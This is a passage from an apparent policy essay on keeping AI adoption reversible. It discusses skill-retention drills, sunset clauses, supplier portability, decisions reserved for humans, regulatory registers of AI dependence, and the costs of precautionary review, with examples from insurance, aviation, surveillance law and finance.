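Drills also have to test the skills most likely to fade. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. After years of automation, their ability to control the plane by hand was mostly intact, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures. An insurance office should therefore test its reviewers on unusual claims, because routine ones would mainly show whether they remember how to fill in the forms.

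These drills can reduce output only slightly. If the office switches off its AI for four of 250 working days a year and gets through half its usual work on those days, it loses 0.8% of its annual output. A hospital or power company might have to rehearse in a simulator instead, since a failed live drill could harm patients or customers.

### Expiry dates

A sunset clause is an expiry date written into a law or permission. France included one in a 2023 law that let the authorities use AI to scan camera footage for events such as crowd surges and abandoned bags around the Paris Olympics, but only until 31 March 2025. An official evaluation found that the software performed unevenly. Parliament voted for an extension anyway, but the Constitutional Council struck it down because Parliament had attached it to an unrelated bill. The government then tried again in a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

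The clause forced an evaluation and a public vote, but lawmakers voted to continue despite the poor results. Similarly, 16 surveillance powers in the US Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

Expiry dates can also discourage useful investment. The US tax credit for wind power lapsed at the end of 1999, 2001 and 2003, and new installations fell by 73% to 93% in the year after each lapse. An AI supplier that could lose its permission to serve a market every year has less reason to develop a product carefully for that market.

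The expiry date also has to come early enough. If the insurance office's permission to use AI expired after 14 months, the office would have only 48 reviewers left and would have to renew. A sunset clause needs to require a successful drill before renewal, because otherwise the old method may no longer be available when the vote is held.

### Making it possible to leave a supplier

Portability rules make it easier to take data and work elsewhere. The EU's Data Act, as passed in 2023, gives cloud customers the right to switch providers after at most two months' notice, normally with a further 30 days for the move. It also abolishes switching charges from January 2027.

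A company that uses AI benefits most from keeping its own instructions, records and test cases. Another model may produce different results with them, so the company also has to test the replacement. A customer that had done both before the US government's order took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 could have moved its work within hours.

Portability schemes can be expensive. British banks reportedly spent about £750 million on a service, launched in 2013, that moves a customer's current account and regular payments to another bank within seven working days. The service worked, but the competition authority later found that only about 3% of personal customers switched banks in a year. The right to leave may still discipline a supplier when few people use it, but £750 million is a lot to spend for that effect.

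Being able to switch AI suppliers also does not preserve manual work. It could speed up the loss of reviewers, because managers may feel safer dismissing them when another model is available.

### Work that only people may do

A law can reserve a decision for people. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI alone deny care as medically unnecessary, so a doctor or another qualified professional has to decide. The law protects patients, and it also preserves a skill by keeping some experts employed and in practice.

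Reserving a role for an expert works only if the expert really reviews each case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a matching program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. At the reported speed, all the reviews would have taken about 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 75 doctors for those two months. A meaningful reserved role would have required roughly that much work, which explains why a company might prefer one that exists only in name.

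The person also needs permission to disagree. Fujimoto and Benz recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's warning of five American missiles to be a false alarm. Reflected sunlight had triggered the satellite warning. One lucky case doesn't prove that people generally judge better than machines, but an officer ordered to approve every alert would have provided no safeguard.

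### Information that nobody holds alone

All these tools can work in one office and still fail across an industry. Suppose ten insurers have each kept 30 reviewers and plan to hire 20 more in an emergency, but only 60 suitable people are available. Any one insurer could carry out its plan, but if a fault in a shared model hit all ten at once, they would need to hire 200 people.

No single organisation can see this problem. An AI developer knows how much its customers use a model but not how many reviewers they have kept. Each insurer knows its own staffing but not its competitors' emergency plans, and a regulator may know none of this. Environmental officials faced the same difficulty in San Francisco Bay, where a federal review in the 1990s noted that decisions by more than 400 agencies could affect a single mile of the delta.

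European financial regulators have built part of a solution. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers, and to plan how they would stop using those that support critical functions. Supervisors combine the registers to find suppliers that many firms depend on, and in November 2025 they named 19 as critical. The registers don't include how many employees could do the work by hand. A regulator could add that number, along with the date and result of the last drill.

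Companies would object to revealing their weaknesses to competitors, so the regulator should collect the figures in confidence and publish only totals. It would also need to check some of the figures. Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms inspectors can rely on physical measurements that independent experts can verify, while there is no comparable way to reveal harmful behaviour by AI in advance. Reversibility is easier to check, because an inspector can count trained reviewers and time a drill without understanding how the model works.

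### The price of caution

Critics can object that such reviews would delay useful technology because of harms that may never happen, and NEPA provides good evidence for their view. In its 2025 ruling, the Supreme Court complained that fear of lawsuits had led agencies to take "ever more time" and write increasingly long studies. The Council on Environmental Quality had earlier found that full impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of 4.5 years. At the recent pace of Claude Opus releases, 23 to 39 new versions would come out in that time.

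Delay can also harm people. The AI that may have weakened Polish doctors' unaided skills helps doctors find more growths while they are using it. In a 2023 review of 21 randomised trials, doctors found adenomas in 44% of patients examined with AI and 36% of those examined without it. A regulator that kept the software out of clinics to protect doctors' skills would have to justify the cancers doctors missed as a result.

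The review proposed here would avoid most of that delay, because releases could continue during the review and expansion would stop only at a level chosen beforehand. But a stop would still cost money. If an insurer would lose $2 million in savings from a one-year stop, and rebuilding its manual department would cost $40 million, the stop pays for itself if it lowers the chance of having to rebuild by more than five percentage points. Nobody knows the chance of having to rebuild for most uses of AI, and a reviewer who dislikes the technology could assume it is high.

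Drills and staff counts can replace some of these guesses with evidence, so it makes sense to measure a few critical functions before giving anyone wide powers to stop expansion. A stop could expire after perhaps six months unless the regulator showed from a new drill that the function was still in danger.
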